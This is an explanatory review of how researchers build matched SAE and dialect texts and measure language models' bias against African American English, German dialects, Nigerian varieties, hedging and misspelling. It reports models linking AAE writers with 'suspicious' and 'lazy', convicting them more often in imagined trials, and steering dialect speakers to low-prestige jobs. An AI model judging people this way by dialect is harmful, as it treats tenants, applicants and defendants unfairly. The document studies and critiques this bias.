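For *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules that insert 11 features of AAE into SAE text. A program labels each word's part of speech and role in the sentence, and each rule then rewrites a particular pattern. One rule deletes *are*, so that "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". Another turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera", but is supposed to apply only when the object is indefinite (*a camera*, not *the camera*). VALUE also swaps words and spellings, such as *wit* for *with*, using a list of 1,988 pairs that the researchers extracted from Blodgett's tweets.

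*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), the successor to VALUE, covers 189 features and 50 dialects. It is based on eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each grammatical feature is in each variety of English. Multi-VALUE applies an obligatory feature wherever it fits, a moderately common one 60 percent of the time, a rare one 30 percent of the time, and an absent one never. It doesn't change vocabulary. Once someone has written the rules, converting each new sentence takes almost no effort. Researchers can also switch on one rule at a time to find out which feature a model reacts to, and no other method isolates features as cleanly.

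Rules make mistakes, though. Three AAE speakers in Atlanta checked 2,556 of VALUE's conversions. For every type of change they checked, at least two of the three accepted at least 91 percent of cases, but for two types all three agreed in only about 58 percent. One rule removed the possessive ending from *Reese's Pieces*. Longer texts are also more likely to contain a mistake, because they need more changes. If each of five changes has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77 percent. When native speakers checked whole questions that Multi-VALUE had converted, 82.7 percent passed in Chicano English but only 66.1 percent in Indian English, where the rules had more features to insert.

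Faulty conversions can make a model look worse at a dialect than it is. BERT, an early language model, scored 77.2 on a reading test in SAE and 70.8 after Multi-VALUE converted the questions into Indian English. When speakers of Indian English corrected the converted questions, it scored 72.3, so nearly a quarter of the apparent loss came from the conversion. Ziems and colleagues expected this kind of problem because the rules can add more dialect features than some people use.

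In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) converted test data for reward models using VALUE and then a second program that respells words to suggest AAE pronunciation. Some of the results are garbled. "Date of birth" became "date of buth", and "other types of financial crimes" became "other tops of financial crimes". A chatbot's refusal, "I cannot fulfill that request", became "I cannot fulfill no request". The rule for double negatives should not have applied, because *that request* is definite. In the new sentence, the chatbot refuses every request instead of one, so a lower score from a reward model may be justified.

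All 17 reward models in the study scored the SAE texts higher on average than these automatic conversions, but results were mixed for pairs written by human translators. Garbling in the conversions may not fully explain the difference, because the human pairs were mostly Groenwold's tweets, which differ from chatbot answers in other ways.

### Asking a language model to convert

A language model can rewrite a whole passage at once, and the result is usually more fluent than what rules produce. For each of five dialects, *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three example sentences and asked it to rewrite questions from 12 existing tests in that dialect. Native speakers rated a random sample of 120 translations on seven-point scales, and the AAE ones averaged 6.28 for both fluency and keeping the meaning. For one sentence, Multi-VALUE's rules produced the AAE version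 "All social mediums applications containing chat features are softwares", while GPT-4o wrote "All social media apps with chat features, they software."

Fluent conversions can still be caricatures. In an arithmetic problem about a man who writes to two friends, GPT-4o's Chicano English version turned the friends into "homies". The example sentences may have encouraged such changes. One of the three for AAE contains "no gud", a misspelling that has nothing to do with the dialect's grammar. The three for Jamaican English are close to standard English, yet GPT-4o produced lines like "If Nancy nuh likkle pickney" (if Nancy is not a little child). Those lines must have come from what the model already associated with Jamaicans, and a test for stereotypes should not draw its materials from such associations.

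Gupta and colleagues' filter also favors heavy conversions. They wanted a difficult test, so they discarded any translation that shared too many word sequences with the SAE original. This removes light conversions, although many people write with only one or two features of their dialect.

Language models also change the content when they rewrite a message in another variety. GPT-4o moved a problem about buying soda to India and changed the price from 25 cents an ounce to 25 paise. This matters little in a math test because the arithmetic still works. In a test of whether a model believes the user, it would invalidate the comparison, because a tenant who claims to pay 1,200 rupees a month is making a different claim from one who claims to pay 1,200 dollars.

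*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler loss in earlier work that gave language models written guidelines along with the eWAVE rules. One guideline's example of a tense change turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum," accidentally dropping *yesterday*. The model learned to delete times, so "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained." A complaint that loses its date becomes less specific, and a reader who believes it less for that reason is not showing prejudice.

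Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to correct the rules before a language model applied them. The linguists, who worked on national varieties and not on AAE, often found the atlas exaggerated or out of date. An earlier system that relied on the atlas had used *thou* in an Irish user's question about a linen closet. Annotators judged the new conversions more natural than those of earlier methods in 98.8 percent of cases.

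### Writing the pairs by hand

Researchers sometimes write the dialect text themselves. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), they wrote 35 pairs of texts with the same content, adding features of African American English from a published list to one text in each pair. They collected 144,402 responses from 19 models, but running a text many times doesn't test whether its wording is odd. They sensibly averaged the responses to each text and compared the averages within each pair, so there are only 15 pairs of one kind and 20 of another to compare.

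A short cue takes the least work to write. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, a study of refusals, Haq and Saldías (2026) kept each task in SAE and changed only the instruction before it. The standard instruction asks for a short one-sentence response. The AAE one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and then asks for a response with the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'" (as printed). *I'ma* is an AAE future form, but the cue also adds slang, a respelling, a scrambled phrase and a request for help, and a model could respond to any of them.

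Haq and Saldías decided against native writers because people who write freely also vary the phrasing, which can change how difficult a prompt is. A tester can reduce this problem by giving writers a list of facts to include and a length to aim for. The greater obstacle is the expense of hiring fluent writers for thousands of messages. A compromise is to have them edit rule-based conversions. Ziems and colleagues invited the Atlanta speakers to keep or replace VALUE's conversions, and the speakers kept about 11,900 and wrote their own versions of about 5,300. They had accepted nearly all of the rules as grammatical, so they evidently wanted more than correct grammar.

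### Checks and placebo texts

Whatever the method, fluent speakers should rate the results, and the wording of the questions matters. In Atlanta, the speakers' judgments varied widely at first. When the researchers talked to them, they found that the speakers mostly agreed about grammar but disagreed about what people could say in which company. The researchers then split the question in two, with a separate ten-point scale for social fit that ran from "not very cool" to "cool". The speakers also disliked the textbook spelling *dey* for *there are*. For a complaint to a landlord, a tester would want to ask whether the two versions mean the same thing, whether the AAE version follows the dialect's rules, and whether anyone would send it to a landlord.

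Back-translation is a further check on meaning. Someone who has not seen the SAE original translates the AAE version back into SAE, and the tester compares the result with the original. The translator has to be fluent in AAE, because a translator's mistake can cancel out the converter's. If a converter wrongly turns *my heater is broken* into *my heater be broken*, a translator who also takes *be* for *is* will restore the original, and the tester won't notice that the AAE sentence described a heater that keeps breaking down.

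Even a perfectly matched pair doesn't show why a model responds worse to the AAE text. It may react to anything unusual, in which case random typos should have a similar effect. Testers can check this with a control, a misspelled SAE text with about as many altered words as the AAE version. They should make several random versions, since some typos may have a larger effect than others. The control is imperfect because AAE mostly rearranges ordinary words, while typos create strings that are rare in a model's training data and can make a writer seem careless. Testers can also add a text in informal but standard English to see how much of the effect comes from register.

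Neither text can show whether a model is reacting to a dialect's low prestige or to the group that speaks it. To distinguish the two, a tester needs a prestigious variety from the same place. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin both suggest a Nigerian writer, but schools and newspapers favor the first. If a model believes both less than SAE, it may be reacting to nationality. If it gives less credence only to the Pidgin, low prestige is a better explanation, but so is difficulty, since Pidgin is much further from SAE. Multi-VALUE leaves out creoles because speakers of other Englishes don't easily understand them. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji include both Nigerian varieties in their tests of models.

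### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model believes a tenant who reports a broken heater. The tester first lists the facts that every version must contain: the heater is broken now, the tenant has no heat, and the tenant told the landlord on Monday. The tester then writes the SAE version before any other, and a few readers who haven't seen the list write down what they learn from that version.

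A careless AAE draft might begin *My heater be broken*, which fluent speakers would reject for the reason above. Leaving out the verb, as in *My heater broken*, gives the right meaning. The finished version also uses *ain't got no* for *don't have any*, so it changes or drops four words of the SAE sentence.

The typo version should therefore have four misspelled words. A program that swaps neighboring letters at random might turn *on Monday* into *no Monday*, so the tester throws out any swap that makes a real word or changes the date. In the informal version, the tester avoids *lol*, which could make the complaint look like a joke.

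| Version | Text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | My heater is broken, I don't have any heat, and I told my landlord on Monday. | Readers report all three facts |
| AAE | My heater broken, I ain't got no heat, and I told my landlord on Monday. | Fluent speakers approve it, and a back-translation keeps the facts |
| Random typos | My haeter is brokne, I don't have any haet, and I tlod my landlord on Monday. | Four words altered, none of them into another word |
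| Informal SAE | my heater's busted, i've got no heat and i told my landlord on monday | Readers report the same facts, and speakers find no AAE grammar |

The AAE version keeps its capitals and commas, so punctuation can't explain a difference between it and the SAE version. If the model gives the SAE complaint a credence of 0.80 and the AAE one 0.70, the tester checks the informal SAE version and the version with typos before blaming the dialect. If the informal SAE version also scores 0.70, informality alone could explain the gap. If the informal version and the one with typos both score 0.79, AAE grammar is the likelier cause, though the model may still have misread it. The tester then repeats the test with many other complaints, because any single sentence may have a peculiarity nobody noticed.

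| Method | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Translating real AAE messages | People wrote the AAE for their own purposes | The translator tidies spelling, slang and tone along with the dialect |
| Converting by rule | Cheap, and can test one feature at a time | Rules misfire or insert too many features |
| Converting with a language model | Cheap and fluent | Caricature, or changes to facts such as dates and prices |
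| Writing by fluent speakers | Natural, and suited to the occasion | Expensive, and writers may vary the content |

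## Testing what models assume about the writer

Researchers can use matched texts to test what a model assumes about the writer of each one. Asking a chatbot directly what it thinks of AAE speakers reveals little, because developers train chatbots not to insult groups of people. Hofmann and colleagues therefore devised matched-guise probing, which adapts the method Lambert used with bilingual speakers in Montreal. They give the model a text without mentioning race or dialect, then compare how it describes the writer when the text is in AAE and when it is in SAE.

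### How matched-guise probing works

The researchers put the AAE text into an unfinished sentence, such as *A person who says "..." tends to be*. They don't wait for the model to finish it. Instead, they take a fixed list of adjectives and look up the probability the model gives each one as the next word. They repeat this with the SAE version. For each adjective, they divide the probability after the AAE text by the probability after the SAE text, take the logarithm, and average the results over all the pairs:

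q(adjective) = average over pairs of log [ p(adjective after AAE text) / p(adjective after SAE text) ]

A positive q means that the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE, and a negative q means that it links it more strongly with SAE. Here is an invented example with three pairs and the adjective *lazy*:

| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
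|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.8 | −0.223 |

The logarithms add up to 0.470, so q is 0.470 / 3 = 0.157. Undoing the logarithm gives 1.17, so *lazy* is typically about 17 percent more probable after the AAE text. Using logarithms lets a doubling in one pair cancel a halving in another. Dividing the two probabilities removes the effect of how common a word is in the model's output overall. If the model gave *lazy* twice the probability after every text, both columns would double and q would stay the same.

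The ratio doesn't show how probable the word was to begin with. Even after the first AAE text, the model would continue with *lazy* only once in 250 attempts, so a large q doesn't mean that the model often calls anyone lazy. Matched-guise probing can therefore detect a leaning that users would hardly ever see in a finished answer.

Small changes to the unfinished sentence can shift the probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann and colleagues used several wordings and averaged the scores. They also ran each test on two sets of tweets. The first was Groenwold's translated pairs, and the second was 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. For the unrelated tweets, they compared the average probability after the AAE tweets with the average after the SAE tweets. These tweets are closer to what people write, but they differ in topic as well as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues combine the two sets in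 their main results because, they say, the sets broadly agree.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models released between 2019 and 2023: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives they used came from the Princeton Trilogy, studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which psychologists asked Americans to pick the five adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012.

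The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English (AAE) were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting AAE, the top five were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*. GPT-3.5 showed the same contrast. Tests that only named the group would have made both models appear favorable toward Black Americans.

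To compare the models with people, Hofmann and colleagues scored how near the top of each model's list the human choices came. A perfect match scores 1, and a random ordering scores about 0.16. GPT-3.5's list for AAE scored 0.47 against the human choices from 1933 but only 0.23 against those from 2012, and the lower score could be due to chance. They also concluded that the models' stereotypes of AAE speakers were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments.

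That comparison is weaker than it sounds because, as Nguyen and Rosseel point out, the people and the models were responding to different material. People in 1933 chose the adjectives they thought best fitted a named group, and their top five included *musical* and *religious* alongside *lazy* and *ignorant*. The models' top five are the adjectives whose scores differed most between two sets of tweets. A fair comparison would have people today rate the writers of the same tweets.

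The contrast between the dialects is better supported. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE one at a time, including habitual *be*, *finna*, *ain't* and the missing *is*. Each one strengthened the stereotypes, though by very different amounts, and texts with more of the features had a stronger effect. Many SAE speakers also use one of the eight, writing *-in* for *-ing*, in casual messages, so part of what the models responded to was not specific to AAE. Further tests by Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from SAE could adequately explain the results.

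They next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average q was −0.046, so the models were on average slightly less likely to link an AAE writer with a job. The jobs the models linked least with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, and those they linked most included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Among the 65 occupations in the prestige analysis, the more strongly the models linked a job with AAE, the lower Americans tended to rank its prestige. The relationship was loose, accounting for about 19 percent of the variation in prestige.

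In the best-known part of the study, the models decided imaginary trials. Each prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime and gave one of the tweets as the defendant's statement. The models chose conviction for 68.7 percent of AAE tweets and 62.1 percent of SAE tweets. When the prompt described a person who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7 percent of AAE tweets and 22.8 percent of SAE tweets.

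A conviction rate above 60 percent based only on an unrelated tweet partly reflects the scoring. Hofmann and colleagues adjusted each outcome for the probability the model gave it when the prompt contained no tweet, so a "conviction" means roughly that the tweet moved the model toward convicting, whichever verdict it would otherwise have given. The meaningful results are the differences of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points, which show that dialect can sway a decision when the model has no relevant evidence. They don't show how much dialect would matter alongside fingerprints and witnesses, or whether it would affect how much credence a model gives an alibi, since the tweets contained no alibis.

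### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but also linked AAE more strongly with the stereotypes of 1933. Better prediction suggests better understanding, so failure to understand the dialect is an unlikely explanation for the adjectives. If it were the cause, the stereotyping should have weakened as the models got larger.

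The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human preferences, to find out what that training does. They measured the strength of the stereotypes as the average q of the adjectives from 1933 minus the average q of all the other adjectives on the list. Favorability runs from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of stereotypes, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
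| Strength of stereotypes, AAE text | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favorability of top adjectives, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favorability of top adjectives, AAE text | −1.146 | −1.029 |

The training made the model's associations much more favorable when Black people were mentioned explicitly, but the small changes for AAE text are within chance. Hofmann and colleagues warn that models with such training "exhibit stronger covert but weaker overt prejudice". Their figures support the claim about overt prejudice but not the claim that covert prejudice is stronger. The gap between the two grew because overt prejudice shrank. The evidence also comes from a single pair of models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

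### Seven German dialects

Newer models show similar associations with dialects unrelated to race in America. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Each prompt then presented two writers, one through the dialect text and the other through its standard German translation.

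In the first task, the model received ten adjectives and had to assign each to either the dialect writer or the standard writer. Five suggested a trait that Germans associate with dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, and five suggested the opposite. Bui and colleagues took the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fitted the stereotype, added the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fitted the opposite, and subtracted 1. If the dialect writer receives four *uneducated* words and one *educated* word, and the standard writer receives the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means every adjective followed the stereotype.

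GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for *uneducated*, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.99 for *careless*. In the second task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which of them should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, which means that about 95 percent of its choices followed the stereotype. The larger model in a family was usually more biased, as in the older study. When the larger and smaller models differed significantly in their reaction to dialect texts, the larger one scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons on adjectives and in all 22 on decisions.

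These scores are close to the maximum partly because the model had to choose between the two writers. If a model assigns a 55 percent probability to *illiterate* describing the dialect writer and always outputs the likelier answer, it will choose that writer every time and score 1, the same as a model that assigns 99 percent. The scores therefore show how consistently a model favors one answer, not how strongly. Some of the associations may also be accurate. Dialect speakers in Germany are more common outside the cities, so a model that places one in the countryside may be using a true generalization, but no comparable generalization justifies describing one as *careless*.

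Bui and colleagues also tested whether the models were just reacting to text that looked wrong. They damaged the standard German by altering about half the words, swapping letters in some and deleting, inserting or replacing others. Except on friendliness, every model showed more bias against real dialect than against the damaged text, and the difference was significant in all of them for carelessness and rural life. This is good evidence that the models distinguish dialect from error. The evidence is imperfect because a text with random words inserted may suggest a corrupted file more than a careless writer.

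The profiles show the same pattern. Words such as *professor* and *researcher* distinguished the profiles of standard German writers, while *linguist* and *dialect* distinguished those of dialect writers. Evidently the models often recognized the dialect and included it in their description of the person. According to the German broadcaster DW, Carolin Holtermann suggests that models trained on web pages may learn these associations from what other people write about dialect speakers, as well as from what the speakers write themselves.

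### Rating texts alone and side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed a model one text at a time, while Bui and colleagues showed it two together. To find out whether this affects the results, Kondapally and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model both ways on Groenwold's pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six pairs of opposites such as politeness and rudeness. The researchers ran each rating five times and kept the most common answer.

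They expressed the results as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the two ratings in a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models saw one tweet at a time, SAE tweets scored better on nearly every trait, but many of the effects were modest. For Llama, nine of the 12 were below 0.5. In all three models, the largest effects were on ratings of how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated a tweet was (0.59 to 0.69 for articulateness), and the smallest was on determination (below 0.2).

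That pattern calls for caution, because the SAE versions of these tweets are tidier as well as standard, and anyone would find a tidied tweet more articulate. The prompts also asked about the tweet, not its writer. If the ratings reflected a stereotype about Black people, they should also show a clear effect on laziness and determination, which are among the oldest stereotypes in the Princeton studies.

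Showing the tweets side by side generally widened the differences. For DeepSeek-V3, Cohen's d exceeded 0.5 on 11 of the 12 traits, compared with eight when the model saw one tweet at a time, and the average effect grew by about half. The average size of the gap between the two ratings also grew, so the increase did not come only from steadier ratings, which can raise Cohen's d even when the average difference stays the same. Other versions of Llama showed differences in the same direction, with smaller effects in the side-by-side test.

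Kondapally and colleagues treat any gap above zero as evidence of bias, which is too strict. They ignore which tweet scored higher when they calculate the gap, so random variation can only increase it. Even a model with no bias about AAE would show some gap between two SAE paraphrases of the same tweet, and a tester would need that gap as a baseline.

The widening may occur partly because a model can compare two tweets with the same content only by their form. A hiring tool that ranks applicants makes similar comparisons, though real applicants also differ in what they say. A chatbot normally reads one user's message without comparing it to anyone else's, so the smaller effects are more relevant to ordinary conversation.

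### Reliable, trustworthy, shady

Most of the adjectives so far have little to do with whether to believe someone, since a rude person can be a reliable witness. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026), by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, uses words more closely related to credibility. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the positive words include *reliable*, *trustworthy* and *capable*, and the negative ones include *shady*, *corrupt* and *unstable*.

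Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and tested ten open-weight models. The prompts presented the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate, to see whether the bias changes as the relationship gets closer. In the interview with Smith, Abdullah says they chose housing partly because of telephone experiments like Baugh's and partly because companies are already proposing AI tools for rental platforms.

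Dalhousie News reports that the study found models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes, based on more than half a million scores. With 260 sentence groups, four varieties, three settings and ten models, there are 31,200 combinations, so each one produced at least 16 scores on average. The number of sentence groups matters more than the total number of scores for protecting the result against odd wording, and 260 is a reasonable number but not a huge one.

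Including both Nigerian varieties helps to separate bias against Nigerians from bias against low-prestige English, but a variety that has prestige in Nigeria may not have it elsewhere. Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, found that GPT-4 gave lower marks for professionalism to news texts in Nigerian English, the variety used by the country's national media, and described local features as informalities or errors. The study used only four texts in each variety, so this result is suggestive at best.

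### Misspelling, hedging and accent

Spelling, like dialect, could affect these judgments. The 217 British people in Nguyen and Rosseel's study gave tweets with ordinary spelling an average of 66 out of 100 for formality and 75 for the writer's carefulness, compared with 22 and 33 for tweets with unusual spelling. They also guessed that the unusual spellers were about 11 years younger. Their ratings depended on the kind of unusual spelling. Swapping two letters in *I'm available today* lowered its formality rating from 67 to 45 and the writer's carefulness rating from 78 to 26, whereas they rated *2day will be better* as very informal but its writer as still moderately careful.

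Models reproduced these judgments much better when they saw both spellings. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.85 when it saw the two tweets together and at 0.65 when it saw one at a time. For the change in rating that each misspelling caused, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.17. The other OpenAI models and those from Google and Meta had correlations between −0.07 and 0.13 when they saw one tweet at a time. These models could still have responded to spelling in single tweets. A model that took 20 points off for every misspelling would also show no correlation, because it would not distinguish the misspellings that bother people from those that don't.

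Hedging can change the meaning of an answer as well as its style. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models rate answers to job interview questions, either plain or softened with phrases such as *I think* and *it seems*. On a five-point scale, the plain answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20 percent lower. (The abstract gives 25.6 percent, apparently because it uses the lower score as the base.) The models also recommended fewer hedging candidates without reservation. They cited missing detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with plain ones, although the content was meant to be identical.

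Kharchenko and colleagues are concerned about women, who hedge more than men in interviews. But the study they cite found 22.1 hedges per thousand words for women and 20.3 for men, and a difference that small would lower women's scores by only a small part of the 0.67 points. It also isn't obvious that the penalty is a mistake. Someone who says *I think the heater failed on Monday* has claimed less than someone who says *the heater failed on Monday*, and a good listener should be less sure of the date. The penalty is unfair if the speaker hedges out of politeness, which a model can't easily tell from doubt. A dialect feature such as habitual *be* doesn't create this difficulty, because it doesn't express doubt.

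A model that judges content doesn't necessarily give lower scores for bad spelling. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that scores students' short answers about situations such as a quarrel within a project team. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check each answer for specific features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a simple statistical formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan randomly altered characters in 545 real answers. With 30 percent of characters altered, so that *results indicate* might become *esflts indicape*, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. It dropped sharply only at about 40 percent, when the text was turning into gibberish.

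Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system, and they designed it to disregard writing quality, so other scoring tools may do worse. Random errors also differ from dialect. Still, the result suggests that what a model is asked matters a great deal. Asking what kind of person writes like this invites a judgment about spelling, unlike asking whether the answer proposes a way to settle the quarrel.

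Speech gives a model more to react to than spelling does. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study, published in November, of how models score spoken interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. A shared script rules out differences in content, grammar and spelling, which no comparison of AAE and SAE text can do, but voices can still differ in speed and fluency as well as accent. Pronunciation may be fair to score in a language test, but it seldom is in a job interview.

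### Whether naming the dialect shrinks the bias

Hofmann and colleagues found that models responded more favorably when the prompt named the group than when it quoted the dialect. Bui and colleagues found the reverse. In some of their prompts, they replaced the dialect text with a description such as *Writes in Alemannic German dialect*. When the two kinds of prompt gave significantly different scores, naming the dialect produced the larger bias in 70 percent of cases for adjectives and 88 percent for decisions. Like Kondapally and colleagues, they present this as contradicting earlier work.

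The studies did not name the same thing, however. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the other two named a dialect.

| Study | What the prompt stated | What the model saw | Effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Black or white | No sample of writing | More favorable than for AAE text |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect or standard German | Two descriptions, no samples | Usually more bias than for dialect text |
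| Kondapally and colleagues | AAE or SAE | One labeled tweet | Less bias in two of three models |
| Kondapally and colleagues | AAE or SAE | Two labeled tweets | More bias in two of three models |

Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, and probably much less hard to protect speakers of Alemannic. That difference alone could produce both results. The tasks also differ. When Bui and colleagues' prompt said only that one writer used dialect and the other didn't, the model had to assign *illiterate* to one of them with no other information. An encyclopedia article, even one in Bavarian, is evidence that its author is literate.

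Kondapally and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. They added the dialect label to a tweet, so the model always had some writing to judge. The label increased bias mainly when the model had to compare two tweets, though in the small OpenAI model they tested, it did so even with a single tweet. A proper test would give the same models the same task with the text alone, the dialect label alone, the race label alone, and the text with each label. Without that test, there is no good reason to think that labels always have the same effect. A developer who tests a model only with prompts that mention race learns very little about how it judges dialect.

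### Whether judgments about a stranger carry over to the user

Nearly all these prompts ask the model to describe someone other than the user, such as *a person* who says something or *Writer B*, who writes in a certain way. In a chat, nobody asks the model to describe the user, and developers have trained it to help whoever is typing. So even if every figure above is correct, the model may not treat its own users differently based on their dialect.

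This objection has some merit. Completing *A person who says this tends to be* may show only that the model has learned what people tend to write about AAE speakers. Sociolinguists also know what people write, but they don't usually think their AAE-speaking acquaintances are lazy. The problem is worse when the model can't answer *I can't tell*, because the task then forces a judgment even if the model would never otherwise have relied on one.

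Bui and colleagues' results also show that the adjectives a model assigns to a writer can be a poor guide to its decisions about that writer. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly. When the models assigned adjectives, they gave the unfriendly ones more often to the dialect writer in nine of the 14 cases with a significant result. But when they had to match the two writers with a chatty new colleague and a distant one, or make similar choices, their decisions followed the human stereotype. If a model's adjectives don't predict which colleague it would match with a writer, they may not predict how it would answer that writer's question about a lease. Adjectives and decisions did agree on the other five traits.

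The objection is much weaker when the writer really is a third party. A landlord who pastes an applicant's email into a chatbot and asks whether the person sounds reliable is nearly repeating Abdullah and Orji's experiment, and so is an employer who asks it to compare two cover letters. In both cases, the chatbot's output is a judgment about a stranger, and it may determine who gets the apartment or the job.

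Researchers could test whether the objection holds in conversations with users by taking two measurements from the same model on several hundred complaints, each written in both SAE and AAE. They would measure how much less the model associates *trustworthy* with the writer of the AAE version and, separately, how much less credence it gives that version when the tenant is the user. If the complaints with the largest drops in the first measurement also had the largest drops in the second, the adjectives would be an easily measured warning sign of disbelief. If the two were unrelated, a model could link AAE with *shady* and still believe users who write in it, and a developer who trained away that association would not make the model more likely to believe the tenant.

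## Testing how far models believe a report

The most direct test of whether a model believes someone is to give it that person's report and see how far its beliefs move. Some researchers ask a model how likely a reporter is to be right, then check how much weight it gives the report. Others ask a model a question, have a user assert a different answer, and count how often the model changes its answer.

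### The two-urn game

Real reports make poor test material because nobody knows exactly how credible they are. Arnold and colleagues avoided this problem by using a type of game that psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people revise their beliefs.

There are two urns of colored chips. The red urn has, say, 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and the blue urn has the reverse. Someone picks one urn, and the player has to work out how likely it is to be the red one. The player sees one chip from it. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and announces its color, but the player never sees that chip.

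In the study, the announcement was true 80 percent of the time, though the researchers didn't tell the models this. The model read a short description of the reporter, such as "a Black male professor" or just "another participant", and stated how likely the reporter was to be truthful, a number called the assigned reliability, q. It explained its choice in two or three sentences, then combined the report with its own chip to reach a final belief about the urn. Asking for q separately keeps the model's judgment of the reporter separate from its arithmetic.

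Suppose the two urns are equally likely at the start and the only evidence is a reporter who announces red. If the urn is the red one, this can happen in two ways. Either the chip is red and the reporter tells the truth, or the chip is blue and the reporter gets it wrong. The same reasoning works for the blue urn:

- Chance of a red report from the red urn: 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q
- Chance of a red report from the blue urn: 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

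Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, divides the first chance by the sum of both. The sum is 1, so the probability of the red urn after the report is 0.3 + 0.4q.

| Assigned reliability (q) | Probability of the red urn | What the report is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | As much as a chip the player sees |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | Somewhat less |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | A little |
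| 0.5 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| 0.0 | 0.30 | As much as a chip, but in reverse, since the reporter is always wrong |

If the model has already seen a red chip of its own, it starts from a probability of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. A red report with a reliability of 0.8 multiplies those odds by 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63, which raises the probability to 0.79. A report with a reliability of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 0.70.

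This all assumes that models do the arithmetic correctly. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that models did not consistently revise their confidence as Bayes' rule requires when the evidence varied in quality. But in the urn game, where the numbers are given explicitly, nine of the ten setups that Arnold and colleagues tested combined the evidence almost perfectly. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose final belief was clearly off in 20 percent of sessions. For the other models, the stated q is a good measure of how much weight they gave the report.

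### Declining to assess and distrusting

A model that distrusts a reporter might set q at 0.6, which gives the report a little weight. If it declines to assess the reporter, it sets q at exactly 0.5, which gives the report none. In many sessions q was exactly 0.5, while in any setup at most 1.4 percent of sessions had a q between 0.5 and 0.6. This suggests that declining is not just extreme distrust, which would have made answers gradually rarer toward 0.5.

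The prompt defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have led the models to answer 0.5. When Arnold and colleagues removed the definition, models declined less often, but 11.7 percent of sessions still gave exactly 0.5 and none fell just above it. The racial difference also remained, at 27 percent for Black reporters and 3 percent for white reporters.

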